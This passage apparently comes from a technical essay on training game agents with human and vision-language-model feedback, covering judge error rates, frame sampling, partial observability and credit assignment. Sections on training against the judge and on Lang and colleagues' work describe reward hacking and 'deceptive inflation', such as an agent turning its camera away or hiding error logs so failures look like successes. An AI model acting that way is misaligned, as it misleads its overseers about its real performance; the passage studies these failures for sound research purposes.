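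The researchers trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using an updated version of Christiano's method and a newer algorithm called PEBBLE. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when judges could make mistakes. Treating every label as slightly uncertain barely helped. On the harder walking task, agents learned more from judges who could declare a tie or skip a pair than from judges who always made the correct choice. This is a good reason to give people who judge gameplay both options.

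B-Pref may understate the problem for game agents, because its agents received the robot's joint positions instead of images, and the true reward changed at nearly every step. But its agents also started without human play to imitate, and a base agent that already moves sensibly may need fewer labels and tolerate more mistakes in them. This may have been true of the Playhouse agent, which kept imitating people throughout its training.

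A developer can reduce errors by having three people judge each pair and taking the majority's choice. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The watching time triples, to 100 minutes for a hundred pairs of ten-second clips and 50 hours for a hundred pairs of five-minute episodes. In principle, judging three different pairs once each gives about twice as much information as judging one pair three times. But the algorithms in B-Pref performed poorly with wrong labels, so a smaller set with fewer errors may still produce a better agent. Extra judges help much less when a clip confuses everyone in the same way, because their mistakes are no longer independent.

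## Vision-language models as judges of gameplay

Chatbot developers avoid much of the cost of human judging by having a language model judge the answers. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) described rewards from pretrained models as a key approach in language-model research and tried to apply it to agents in visual worlds. For gameplay, the judge has to be a vision-language model (VLM).

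AI feedback suits text because the judge receives every word of both answers and was trained on vast amounts of text, including reviews, corrections and graded work. Such judges still make mistakes. Luo and colleagues note that a language model may prefer its own outputs and that a judge can share errors with the model it judges.

Some of these advantages carry over to video. A developer can still write the criteria in words, and judging still takes little compute. *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,734 small games, used a VLM that processed about 277 five-minute recordings an hour on one graphics processor. A person would need about three working days to watch those 23 hours of footage. But the VLM received only one frame a second, at reduced size, and a VLM may also know little about the game it is judging.

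### Matching a picture to a sentence

The oldest of these methods measures how well a picture fits a description. It uses models such as CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors with two separate networks. Training on captioned images brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. *MineDojo*, a research framework for Minecraft agents, introduced a version called MineCLIP, trained on YouTube videos of the game. MineCLIP scores how well a 16-frame snippet matches a sentence, as The Decoder reported, and the agent receives that score as its reward. *MineDojo* (2022) reports that MineCLIP's scores agreed well with human evaluation.

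Rocamonde and colleagues used ordinary CLIP on single frames, without any further training. Let $\mathbf g$ be the vector for the goal sentence and $\mathbf s$ the vector for the current frame, both scaled to length 1. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R = \mathbf g \cdot \mathbf s.$$

The team also tried adding a neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot", with its own vector $\mathbf b$. They projected $\mathbf s$ partly onto the line through $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf g$, which removes some of what has nothing to do with the difference between the two descriptions:

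$$R_\alpha = 1 - \tfrac12\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}(\mathbf s) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf s - \mathbf g\big\|^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine again, and with $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line counts.

The team trained a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses, using the plain cosine and sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For five of the poses, it succeeded in every test run. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of runs and never managed to cross its arms. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP could not tell the difference. The humanoid also never stood on one leg, which its round feet may have made impossible.

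The appearance of the scene affected the results. In the simulator's original colours, kneeling succeeded in 36% of runs. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Only the largest of four CLIP models could teach the pose. A game with an unusual art style may therefore need a judge trained on it, as MineCLIP was on Minecraft.

Similarity is also a poor measure of progress. A player beside a tree may match the sentence "chop down a tree" almost as well before the first blow as just before the last. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* argues that ordinary video-text similarity is too coarse for reinforcement learning, and adds the degree of task completion to the model's training.

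### Comparing two pictures

VLMs that answer in text can also replace the human judge in preference training. In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an agent practises a task while the system stores images of what happens. At intervals, the system picks random pairs of these images and asks a VLM to describe how well each one achieves a written goal. It then gives the VLM this analysis in a second prompt and asks which image is better. If the VLM answers that there is no difference, the system discards the pair. The system trains a reward model on the remaining answers with the same Bradley–Terry loss used for human preferences, and the agent continues to practise with the updated rewards.

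Wang and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, opening a drawer and folding a cloth. On six of them, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons made using the true reward. The two-step prompt gave better results than a single question on three of the four tasks where the team compared them.

Asking the VLM for a score between 0 and 1 worked less well than asking it for comparisons. On the drawer task, most scores were zero, so the reward model learned to always output zero. More recently, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reported that absolute ratings make more effective use of a VLM than comparisons do on control, navigation and robot-arm tasks. How the developer turns the answers into a reward may matter as much as whether they ask for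 ratings or comparisons.

The VLM in Wang's experiments made more mistakes, and more often reported no difference, when the two images showed similar progress. This is a problem for preference tuning because a competent base agent produces many runs that differ only slightly. The experimental conditions were also easier than those in a commercial game. The method assumes that success is visible in an image or a sequence of images, and the experiments used single images. On the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm transparent to keep it from interfering with the VLM's assessment of the object.

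### Scoring a recording against a rubric

Newer judges assess a whole recording. In PlaySuite, the VLM receives the frames, some information about the game and a list of events, such as a rising score, a new area, a completed objective or a victory screen. It identifies which events are visible and when. A fixed rule converts this output into one of five levels: none, minimal, partial, substantial or completed. This avoids asking the VLM for an overall impression, and a person can check each identified event against the video.

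Varghese and colleagues compared the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, with six people on 60 recordings. Its rating was within one level of a person's in 90.4% of comparisons, compared with 93.0% between two people. For two other VLMs, the figures were only 77.3% and 81.2%, so one judge's agreement with people is weak evidence of another's.

"Within one level" is a lenient test on a five-level scale, especially when most agents in the benchmark played badly. On the larger set of games, without a history of earlier moves, at least 80% of each model's runs fell below the partial level according to the judge. If play in the 60 recordings was similar, a judge that always answered "minimal" would have come within one level most of the time.

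Krippendorff's alpha is stricter because it accounts for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.624 for the six people and 0.605 with the VLM as a seventh rater. Only 6 of the 21 pairs of raters include the VLM, so the small drop implies an alpha of roughly 0.56 for those pairs. The VLM was somewhat less reliable than another person would have been, and the people themselves agreed only moderately.

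VLM judges do worse when they must decide whether something in a game works. In *SWE-Game*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,200 behaviours in 100 games built by coding agents, such as whether touching spikes hurts the player. A VLM that watched video accepted 81.4% of the working behaviours and caught 75.4% of the defective ones. Programs that ran the games and inspected their internal state accepted 90.9% and caught 94.3%. The VLM was better at judging visual quality, where its scores for 200 clips had a rank correlation of 0.829 with human ratings.

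Suppose a game agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. A judge with these error rates would accept about 81 of the successes and 221 of the 900 failures, so only 27% of the accepted runs would be real successes. A judge of agents may have different error rates, but when success is rare, even a modest rate of false acceptance makes most of the positive labels wrong.

Raw agreement can overstate how well a model's judgments match people's, because some agreement happens by chance. Luo and colleagues cite PlaytestArena, a benchmark in which an agent plays generated browser games and judges them against written criteria. The agent agreed with people on 87.9% of criteria, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.66. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement.

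### What falls between two frames

Suppose that an agent presses a button for 0.2 seconds to dodge an attack. The press itself doesn't appear on the screen, and the dodge may be visible only while it lasts. If it lasts $d$ seconds and the judge receives $f$ evenly spaced frames a second, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

$$P(\text{visible}) = \min(1, d f).$$

This assumes that the dodge is equally likely to begin at any point between two frames.

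| Frames a second | Chance of showing a 0.2-second dodge | Frames in a five-minute recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 300 |
| 2 | 40% | 600 |
| 5 | 100% | 1,500 |

At one frame a second, the judge has an 80% chance of missing any single dodge and about a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of missing all five dodges in a fight. It may still see that the agent is unharmed, but that could equally mean the opponent missed.

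Sampling frames can also hide the order of events. Suppose two players strike each other 0.4 seconds apart and both wounds stay visible. At one frame a second, there is a 60% chance that no frame falls between the blows. Both wounds then first appear in the same frame, and the judge cannot tell from them who attacked first. On a server where players may defend themselves but not start fights, whether the agent behaved well depends on who attacked first.

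PlaySuite hardly tested its judge on agents that act as fast as twenty times a second. In the games that provided 45 of the 60 recordings, agents acted about once every three seconds, so the judge received about three frames for each decision. At that frame rate, an agent acting twenty times a second makes about twenty decisions between frames.

Raising the frame rate of a long recording adds a lot of tokens. A five-minute recording at one frame a second already takes up tens of thousands of tokens, and PlaySuite's judge had room for 65,536, so five times as many frames of the same size would probably not fit. A higher rate is much more practical for a ten-second run to a jump pad, which contains only 100 frames at ten frames a second. For longer play, a developer could use the recorded controls to find the important moments and send the judge more frames from around them.

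Another option is to give the judge text instead of video. The judge in *RTSGameBench* (2026) reads a log of the simulator's full state to check whether generated strategy games behave as intended. This restores much of the advantage that AI feedback has with chat, but only if the developer can get such a log and it records what matters. For example, it is easier to record a companion's position than whether it crowded the player.

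### When judging is easier than playing

A model can be a useful judge of games that it plays badly. Qwen3.5-9B, the judge in PlaySuite, was nearly as consistent as a person in rating progress. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had the same model play 50 web games, and before further training it made only 14.3% progress on the average task. The games and measures differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is in the expected direction. Recognising a win may only require reading the word "victory", while winning requires finding the controls, timing actions and recovering from mistakes.

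The case for VLM judges is strong when the final screen shows whether the agent succeeded, as it does when the task is to reach a jump pad or build a house. A low frame rate does little harm in these cases, and the judge doesn't need to be good at the game.

A studio often has a better way than a vision-language model (VLM) to detect whether an agent won. Jiang and colleagues had a coding agent connect each game's internal variables to a progress measure and a success test, so scoring needed neither a person nor a VLM. A VLM judge is more useful when a game's internals are inaccessible, or for qualities that are hard to test in code. Preference tuning mostly concerns those qualities, such as whether a companion stole every kill, and the final screen may show the same victory either way. Chen's result on visual quality is encouraging evidence that a VLM can match human taste, but it concerns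 how a game looks, not how an agent treats the people playing with it.

### Training an agent against the judge

An agent that learns from a judge's verdicts also learns from the judge's mistakes, and the harm depends on whether those mistakes are random. Suppose each run earns one point if the judge accepts it. If the judge makes mistakes at random, at Chen's error rates, a real success earns 0.81 points on average and a failure earns 0.25. Reinforcement learning still favours success, but the difference is only 0.56 points, compared with 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes.

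Now suppose the judge always accepts one particular quarter of the failures, such as those in which the agent stops in front of something that looks like the goal. Each of these earns the same full point as a real success and may be far easier to produce, so training can teach the agent to produce mostly these failures. Measuring the judge's accuracy on the original recordings would not reveal the problem, because those recordings contained few such failures.

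VLM mistakes are probably more systematic than random. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5.5 score the same evidence of gameplay ten times, and the scores hardly changed. GPT-5.5 also gave slightly higher scores overall than human judges did. Stable scores are convenient for ranking agents, but taking the majority verdict from three runs of the same judge would remove few of its errors. Asking a different VLM would help more, provided that it does not make the same mistakes.

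PlaySuite's scoring rule suits a benchmark meant to measure how far an agent gets, but as a reward it could give credit for merely apparent progress. An agent that picked up one coin and walked into one new room would receive the second-highest level, even if it died straight afterwards, because deaths don't affect the score. In a first-person game, an agent rewarded for how closely the screen matches a sentence might also learn to point the camera at the object named in it.

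The earlier experiments give some reason for optimism. Wang's learned rewards were noisy, with many small peaks along the way to success, yet the agents still learned the tasks. The system kept collecting comparisons of new images from the agent's practice, so the reward model could correct its errors as the behaviour changed. Such correction works only when the VLM can recognise the new fault. Rocamonde and colleagues also trained successful agents, but left the robustness of such rewards under stronger optimisation to future work.

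Luo and colleagues recommend testing whether an improvement holds up in situations withheld from training, under independent engine checks and in human review. Human review is quick for short tasks. A person needs about 17 minutes to watch 100 ten-second runs that the judge accepted, and can do this once before training and once after. If the share of false successes has risen, the agent has improved more at passing the judge than at the game.

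## What the player, the judge and the game engine can each see

Premise 4 is that judges see what matters. The jump-pad experiment met it easily because the ranking program had access to which pad the agent had reached. In an ordinary match, the engine, the agent and the judge have different information about the same events, and people and VLMs can judge only what they are shown.

The engine has the full state $s_t$, including the position and health of every character, even those behind walls. The agent has only the part of its history $h_t$ that is still in its memory. The *Bleeding Edge* agent's memory held about three seconds of play, and Jelley and colleagues gave it no privileged information, such as its location on the map. The judge sees a recording. A silent clip of the agent's screen may contain less information than the agent received, while a replay showing the whole map contains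 more.

A judge whose replay shows more than the agent could see may penalise a reasonable guess. Suppose opponents are waiting in one of two corridors, and the left one is clear in 60% of matches. An agent that cannot tell where they are should go left, but a judge who can see the ambush will prefer going right in the other 40%. With five comparisons from different matches, there is a 32% chance that most labels favour the wrong corridor. With 101 comparisons, the chance is about 2%. More labels solve the problem here, but they would not if the less common ambush did much more harm, as in the jump-pad example.

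A fairer standard is the reward the agent could expect given what it knew. Let $b(s \mid h)$, the agent's belief, be the probability of state $s$ given the history $h$. The expected reward for action $a$, as Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) define it in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, is

$$r_b(h,a) = \sum_s b(s \mid h)\, r(s,a).$$

Developers could bring human judgements closer to this standard by first showing judges the agent's own view and asking them about the decision before revealing how it turned out.

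### A retreat from a doorway

Suppose a game agent that receives sound as well as images hears footsteps in a room. Ten seconds later it reaches the doorway, sees nobody inside, and backs away. Backing away is sensible because an enemy is probably hiding there. A judge who gets only the last three seconds, without sound, sees the agent back away from a room that looks empty and marks it down for cowardice.

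An ordinary reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ depends on the current state and action. Even the engine's full state may not be enough to judge this retreat, because it shows where the enemy is now, not what the agent heard ten seconds ago. If the enemy has since left by a window, the retreat was still reasonable. The reward therefore has to depend on the history, as in the definition that *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses:

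$$r_t = r_t(o_1,\dots,o_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

A reward model rarely needs every detail of that history. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a memory that carries forward whatever matters for later rewards. In the notation used here, with $m_t$ for the memory, the two steps are

$$m_{t+1} = \delta(m_t,o_t,a_t), \qquad r_t = R(o_t,a_t,m_{t+1}).$$

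The function $\delta$ updates the memory and $R$ computes the reward. At the doorway, $m_t$ could simply be the time since the last footsteps.

The judge and the reward model both need access to the earlier sound. Suppose footsteps precede 20% of visits to the doorway, and a judge with that access prefers retreating after footsteps and advancing otherwise.

| Judge's recording | Reward model's input | What the reward model learns |
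|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds, silent | any length, with or without sound | advancing is always better |
| 15 seconds, with sound | 3 seconds, silent | advancing is always better, by about 1.4 points |
| 15 seconds, with sound | 15 seconds, with sound | retreating is better after footsteps |

In the second row, the labels are correct, but the reward model learns only the overall log-odds, $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$, as it did without information about the opponents at the jump pads. In the third row, the reward model is correct, but the agent also needs to remember the footsteps. At ten frames a second, the footsteps are 100 frames in the past, well outside a 32-frame context. An agent with that context would probably learn to advance every time, since advancing is right in 80% of visits.

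### Reward models with memory

Most research on learning from preferences assumes that each moment's reward depends only on the current state and action, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Early and colleagues used five simple tasks to test the effect of this assumption. In one, an agent had to collect a key before entering a treasure zone, but the recorded state contained only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted the total reward of a run with a mean squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for three models with memory. A program generated the labels, and the tasks were designed to require memory.

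Results with human preferences are more mixed. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on human comparisons and used them to train simulated robots. In mazes, the robots' average score was 49 with a transformer reward model that receives earlier events, 20 with a memoryless one, and 59 with the task's true reward. On robot-arm tasks, the transformer led the memoryless model by only 75 to 73, and an older kind of network with memory scored 69, worse than the memoryless model. The transformer also learns how much weight to give each moment, so memory may not explain its whole advantage.

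In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Playhouse agent and its reward model both used an LSTM, a memory network that carries information forward from step to step. The raters watched from the agent's viewpoint, so the agent, the reward model and the raters had access to similar information.

A model given a longer recording may still fail to use the right part of it. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) tested two vision-language models on tasks that depend on earlier events. Removing only the decisive evidence sharply reduced success. Replacing the full history with one short statement of the relevant fact raised success by more than 30 percentage points. The models evidently had trouble finding or using a fact that was already in their input.

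Long recordings also take a lot of computation to process. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) gives its model a short snippet of video and the model's earlier written reasoning. The model's response time stays constant as the video gets longer, whereas the time needed to process the full video grows almost in proportion to its length. This method would work at the doorway only if the model's written reasoning had mentioned the footsteps when they occurred, before it was clear they would matter.

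Developers should test a reward model's memory on pairs of recordings that begin differently but end identically. *EMBER-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in household tasks, notes that a model may answer correctly from the current scene or a familiar sequence of actions without using the history. So a high score on ordinary clips would not show that the reward model can recognise a justified retreat.

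### When the agent knows more than the judge

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF teaches when judges have less information than the policy. In the paper's model, the policy receives the full state, while the judge receives only observations. The judge forms a belief about what happened and compares runs by their expected value under that belief, with the usual Bradley–Terry randomness.

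Let $G(\tau)$ be the true value of run $\tau$, and let $G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau)$ be the value the judge expects after watching the recording. Standard RLHF treats the judge's choices as comparisons of the runs themselves. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, up to a constant, and trains the policy to maximise $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, instead of $J$, the average of $G$. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons.

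The judge overrates a run by $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\mathrm{obs}}-G)$ or underrates it by $E^- = \max(0, G-G_{\mathrm{obs}})$. Writing $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the averages over a policy's runs gives

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ are both higher, so the policy looks better partly because the judge overrates it more. In overjustification, $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower, so the policy gives up real value to be underrated less.

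Their main theorem compares $\pi^*$, a policy with the highest $J$, to $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$, a policy with the highest $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. It assumes that the same events always produce the same recording and that neither policy is optimal by the other measure. Then $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must show at least one of the two failures. It has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so by the equation above, its difference $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be larger. That requires more overrating, which is deceptive inflation, or less underrating, which is overjustification, or both.

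Game agents often control the camera, so they can affect what the judge sees. Suppose a companion guards a door, and each run is worth 10 if no enemy gets past and 0 otherwise. With the camera on the door, the companion succeeds 60% of the time and the judge scores every run correctly, so the true average and the judge's average are both 6. With the camera turned away, the companion succeeds only 50% of the time, but every recording looks the same. A trusting judge who assumes an 80% success rate scores each of these runs 8. RLHF then trains the agent to turn the camera away, although the true average falls from 6 to 5. This is deceptive inflation, because the failed half of the runs are each overrated by 8, which raises the average overrating from 0 to 4.

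Now suppose that turning away lets the companion watch a second entrance and raises its success rate to 70%. A sceptical judge assumes a rate of only 20% and gives each run a score of 2. RLHF trains the agent to keep the camera on the first door, where the judge can see it working, and the true average falls from 7 to 6. This is overjustification, because the average underrating drops from 5.6 to zero while play gets worse.

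In Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software and a judge reads the log. If the judge is too trusting when the log shows no output, the assistant learns to hide error messages. If the judge is too suspicious, the assistant learns to print long logs that the judge would rather not read. In simulations with synthetic judges, the behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted.

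Neither failure requires the agent to intend to mislead anyone. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a real experiment in which people were misled in a similar way. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but people sometimes gave it positive feedback for merely being in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp on video.

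The theorem assumes that the policy has access to the full state, which a game agent usually lacks. The problem for RLHF remains, because the argument only compares policies and works equally well if $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ are the best policies available to an agent with limited frames and memory. The assumptions of unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation are less realistic, and a real agent may stop learning before it finds the best camera angle.

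### Accounting for what the judge believes

Developers could try to correct for the judge's limited view. When Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure the judge's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four simulated cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. They consider one of the three successes lucky, because the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. If two outcomes always produce the same recording, comparisons can reveal only their average value, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each outcome is.

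The mismatch disappears if the judge knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about what it is likely to have done. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic, but game developers can give judges some of that knowledge through statistics from the engine. A judge who knows that the companion lets enemies past in half of the runs where the camera is turned away would give those runs 5 instead of 8.

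Lang and Forré's later work makes the correction somewhat more practical. It replaces the judge's beliefs about every detail of a run with beliefs about a few features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If a judge approves of a run because it seemed to contain a grasp, the learner can credit grasping rather than the hand's actual position. The work is theoretical, and applying it would still require finding out what judges believe. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models for this.

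*RLHS* (2025) distinguishes missing information from a failure to predict consequences. A judge who hears the footsteps may still not foresee that the agent's retreat will leave a teammate alone. Extending the recording past the retreat would help, but it would also bring back the risk of blaming the agent for bad luck.

Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that also has to infer the hidden state, using an imperfect model of how the world behaves. They split the error in the learned reward into a part that shrinks with more comparisons and a part caused by wrong beliefs about the state, which more comparisons do not remove. Their bound requires the influence of past states to fade quickly, so that even very different states can lead to some of the same next states. A 3D game does not meet this condition, because players at opposite ends of a map will not be in the same place a tenth of a second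 later. Game developers therefore cannot use the bound to estimate how large the error from wrong beliefs might be.

### Training with the engine's hidden state

The engine's state can help in training even though the finished agent will not have it. One method trains an expert that receives the full state, then trains the agent to copy the expert from images. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking tasks in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), usually giving the agent three frames as input. Copying became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the robots' motors.

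They also bound the loss from copying. At each step, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the average probability that the agent's best guess about the state is wrong. If the agent forms the correct belief from its history, draws a state from that belief and takes the expert's action for it, its expected total reward on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most

$$2\sum_t \varepsilon_t$$

below the expert's. With $\varepsilon_t = 0.001$, the bound is 0.2 for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is 2, which is too large to guarantee anything.

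Copying also fails when the agent first needs to gather information. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to be on either side of a doorway. An expert that sees the full state always turns the right way without peeking first. An agent that copies it turns the wrong way half the time and doesn't learn to peek. Reinforcement learning with a reward for surviving could teach it to peek, because peeking improves its chances.

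Such a reward depends on the hidden state, but the agent can still improve its average result. A reward for always aiming at the nearest enemy, even through walls, is worse because the agent cannot know where hidden enemies are. Early and colleagues found that agents did poorly with the true reward when they lacked the hidden information it depended on, such as whether they had already collected the key.

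Another option is to give the hidden state only to the critic, a network that estimates future reward and is needed only during training. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) explains that a critic that receives only the state can bias the policy's updates, but one that also receives the agent's history avoids this. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the extra input can be any signal that depends on the state. A studio could therefore give the critic just the enemy's position while the policy still learns from frames.

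### What a chat judge misses

In an ordinary chat, the judge, the reward model and the policy can all receive the same text, but the judge may still not know whether a cited court case exists or whether a program works. Lang and Forré cite evidence that RLHF can teach language models to mislead people who have too little time or expertise to check answers. A model that gives a convincing false answer exploits the judge's ignorance, much as the companion does when it turns the camera away.

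Language agents that use tools are more like game agents, because a user may rate an answer without opening the web pages behind it, and a command can change files that the judge never inspects. Trial and error can also mislead a judge. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that its video judge can mistake exploration for failure even when the final result is correct, much as a Playhouse rater may mark down a necessary detour.

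A chat reply is a complete record of what the model did, but a recording of play may leave out both the agent's reasons and the effects of its actions. This is a difference in kind, whereas the number of relevant facts a judge lacks differs only in degree between text and games. Tool-using agents resemble game agents in this respect, though developers can usually save their commands and results as text. Game studios control the engine, so they can save the full state and replay the doorway scene with sound, from the agent's side or the enemy's, before asking anyone whether the retreat was cowardly.

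## Assigning credit for one judgement across thousands of actions

When a judge prefers one five-minute match to another, training has to apply that single judgement to thousands of key presses. This is a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which actions in a trajectory caused its good or bad result. Premise 5 is that one score per output is enough to learn from.

### Why one score is enough for a chat reply

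Developers of early chat models mostly used PPO for the reinforcement learning stage. PPO trains a critic, or value function, alongside the policy to estimate partway through a reply how high the final score will be. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that chat models don't need a critic. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a language model gives nearly all its probability to a few tokens at each step, so a noisy update is unlikely to do much damage. Adding a token to a text also has only one possible result, and the reward model scores only the finished reply. The team therefore treated the whole reply as one action and used REINFORCE, as Jelley and colleagues did on the jump pads.

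GPT-4 compared the resulting replies with reference answers. On a summarising task, REINFORCE won 70.7% of comparisons and PPO 67.6%. On a set of dialogues, with Llama as the base model, REINFORCE won 55.3% and PPO 32.0%, although PPO's replies there averaged under 17 tokens, which may explain some of the gap. For credit assignment, a more useful comparison is with a related method that treats each token as a separate action and has a learned value function. It won 70.4% and 52.3% on the same two tests, so finer credit brought no benefit. However, the replies were short, averaging between 16 and 104 tokens in the dialogue tests, depending on the training method.

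With a baseline $b$ added and the jump-pad agent's sixteen controls written out, the REINFORCE update from one run becomes

$$\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid h_t\big),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the run's score and $b$ might be the average score of earlier runs. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but makes it less noisy. If every run scores 10 or 11, an update without a baseline strengthens the actions in all of them almost equally. With a baseline of 10.5, it strengthens the actions in the better runs and weakens those in the worse ones.

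Much of the remaining noise comes from multiplying the update for every choice in the run by the same number. An agent that dodges well in a match its team loses for other reasons becomes less likely to dodge that way again. Suppose a run consists of $n$ independent decisions, the agent gets each right half the time, and the score is the number it gets right. The correlation between any one decision and the score is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for 100 decisions and 0.018 for 3,000. Training needs about $4n$ runs before the useful part of the update to a decision is twice the size of the noise.

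At ten decisions a second, ten-second runs require 400 repetitions, or just over an hour of play. Five-minute runs require 12,000 repetitions, or 1,000 hours. Runs 30 times as long require 30 times as many repetitions, so total play time grows 900-fold.

Theory gives a similar dependence on length. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study a learner that receives one preference for each pair of runs. They bound how far its final policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out logarithms and the number of states and actions, the part of the bound that grows fastest with length is proportional to

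$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta\,H^3}{K}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $K$ is the number of episodes of online practice. The symbol $\delta$ limits the chance that the policy learned from earlier data is not yet close to the best. The largest possible total reward is $H$, so keeping the shortfall to a fixed fraction of it requires $K$ to grow in proportion to $H$, as in the example. A better starting policy reduces $\delta$, which fits Ahmadian's explanation of why chat training is easy. The bound assumes a finite list of states, so it gives no practical estimate for a 3D game.

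Ahmadian and colleagues also tested a better baseline, the average score of the other replies to the same prompt. With four replies per prompt, this raised the win rate on summaries from 70.7% to 77.9%. To use this method, a game developer would have to start several runs from the same state, and chance events may make those runs diverge within seconds.

### Counting the choices

On the jump pads, one score covered 16 choices at each of up to 100 steps, for a total of up to 1,600 choices. In a five-minute episode with the same controls, one score would cover 48,000. The text lengths in the table come from *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models.

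| What one score covers | Choices |
|---|---|
| A typical reply in RLHF | about 500 tokens |
| A ten-second run with sixteen controls | 1,600 control settings |
| An answer by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to a hard competition problem | about 23,000 tokens |
| A five-minute episode with sixteen controls | 48,000 control settings |
| A programming task in one test of language agents | about 131,000 tokens in 64 turns |

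DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it by judging each answer only as right or wrong, so a large number of choices does not by itself rule out training on a single judgement. They had advantages that a game studio may lack: a program could check the answers, and the model could attempt the same question many times from exactly the same start.

The raw counts also overstate the difficulty for games. Players hold controls down, so one decision can account for many identical settings, and most buttons stay up most of the time. A trained policy is nearly certain about many of these settings, and near-certain choices add little to the update. If the policy presses a button with probability $p$, the average squared gradient with respect to the network's output for that button is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.01$. If all 1,600 choices in a ten-second run had $p =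 0.01$, they would add about as much noise as 63 choices with $p = 0.5$.

But the same factor also reduces the useful part of the update, so an agent that rarely tries a good action is slow to learn that the action is good. Jelley and colleagues had this difficulty with the right-hand pad.

Other choices have no effect on the result. In the example with $n$ decisions, adding a thousand irrelevant decisions does not change how much the score varies, so the relevant ones are no harder to learn. The irrelevant ones still receive random updates, which cancel out only over many runs. *CARL* (2025) applies this idea to language agents by rewarding only actions taken in critical states, where the choice determines the outcome.

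Credit is harder to assign when a mistake has a delayed effect. Suppose a companion wastes its only healing item 20 seconds into a match and so cannot save the player at four minutes. The mistake and its consequence are 2,200 steps apart, and the companion may play well in between. Ignoring every choice that did not matter would make the wasted item easier to find, but that requires identifying those choices first.

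### Learning a reward for each step

Judges can assign some of the credit themselves by marking moments within an episode, as they did in the Playhouse. Without such marks, a reward model can still learn a score for each step from preferences between whole clips. Christiano and colleagues did this by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the total reward in each clip, $\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$.

A reward model needs many labels to learn which moments decide people's comparisons. If people usually prefer clips in which the agent helps a teammate, and those clips have little else in common, the model fits the labels best by giving a high reward to the help. The agent can then receive that reward when it helps, instead of a share of a single judgement made five minutes later. The update for each action can also leave out earlier rewards, since the action cannot have caused them.

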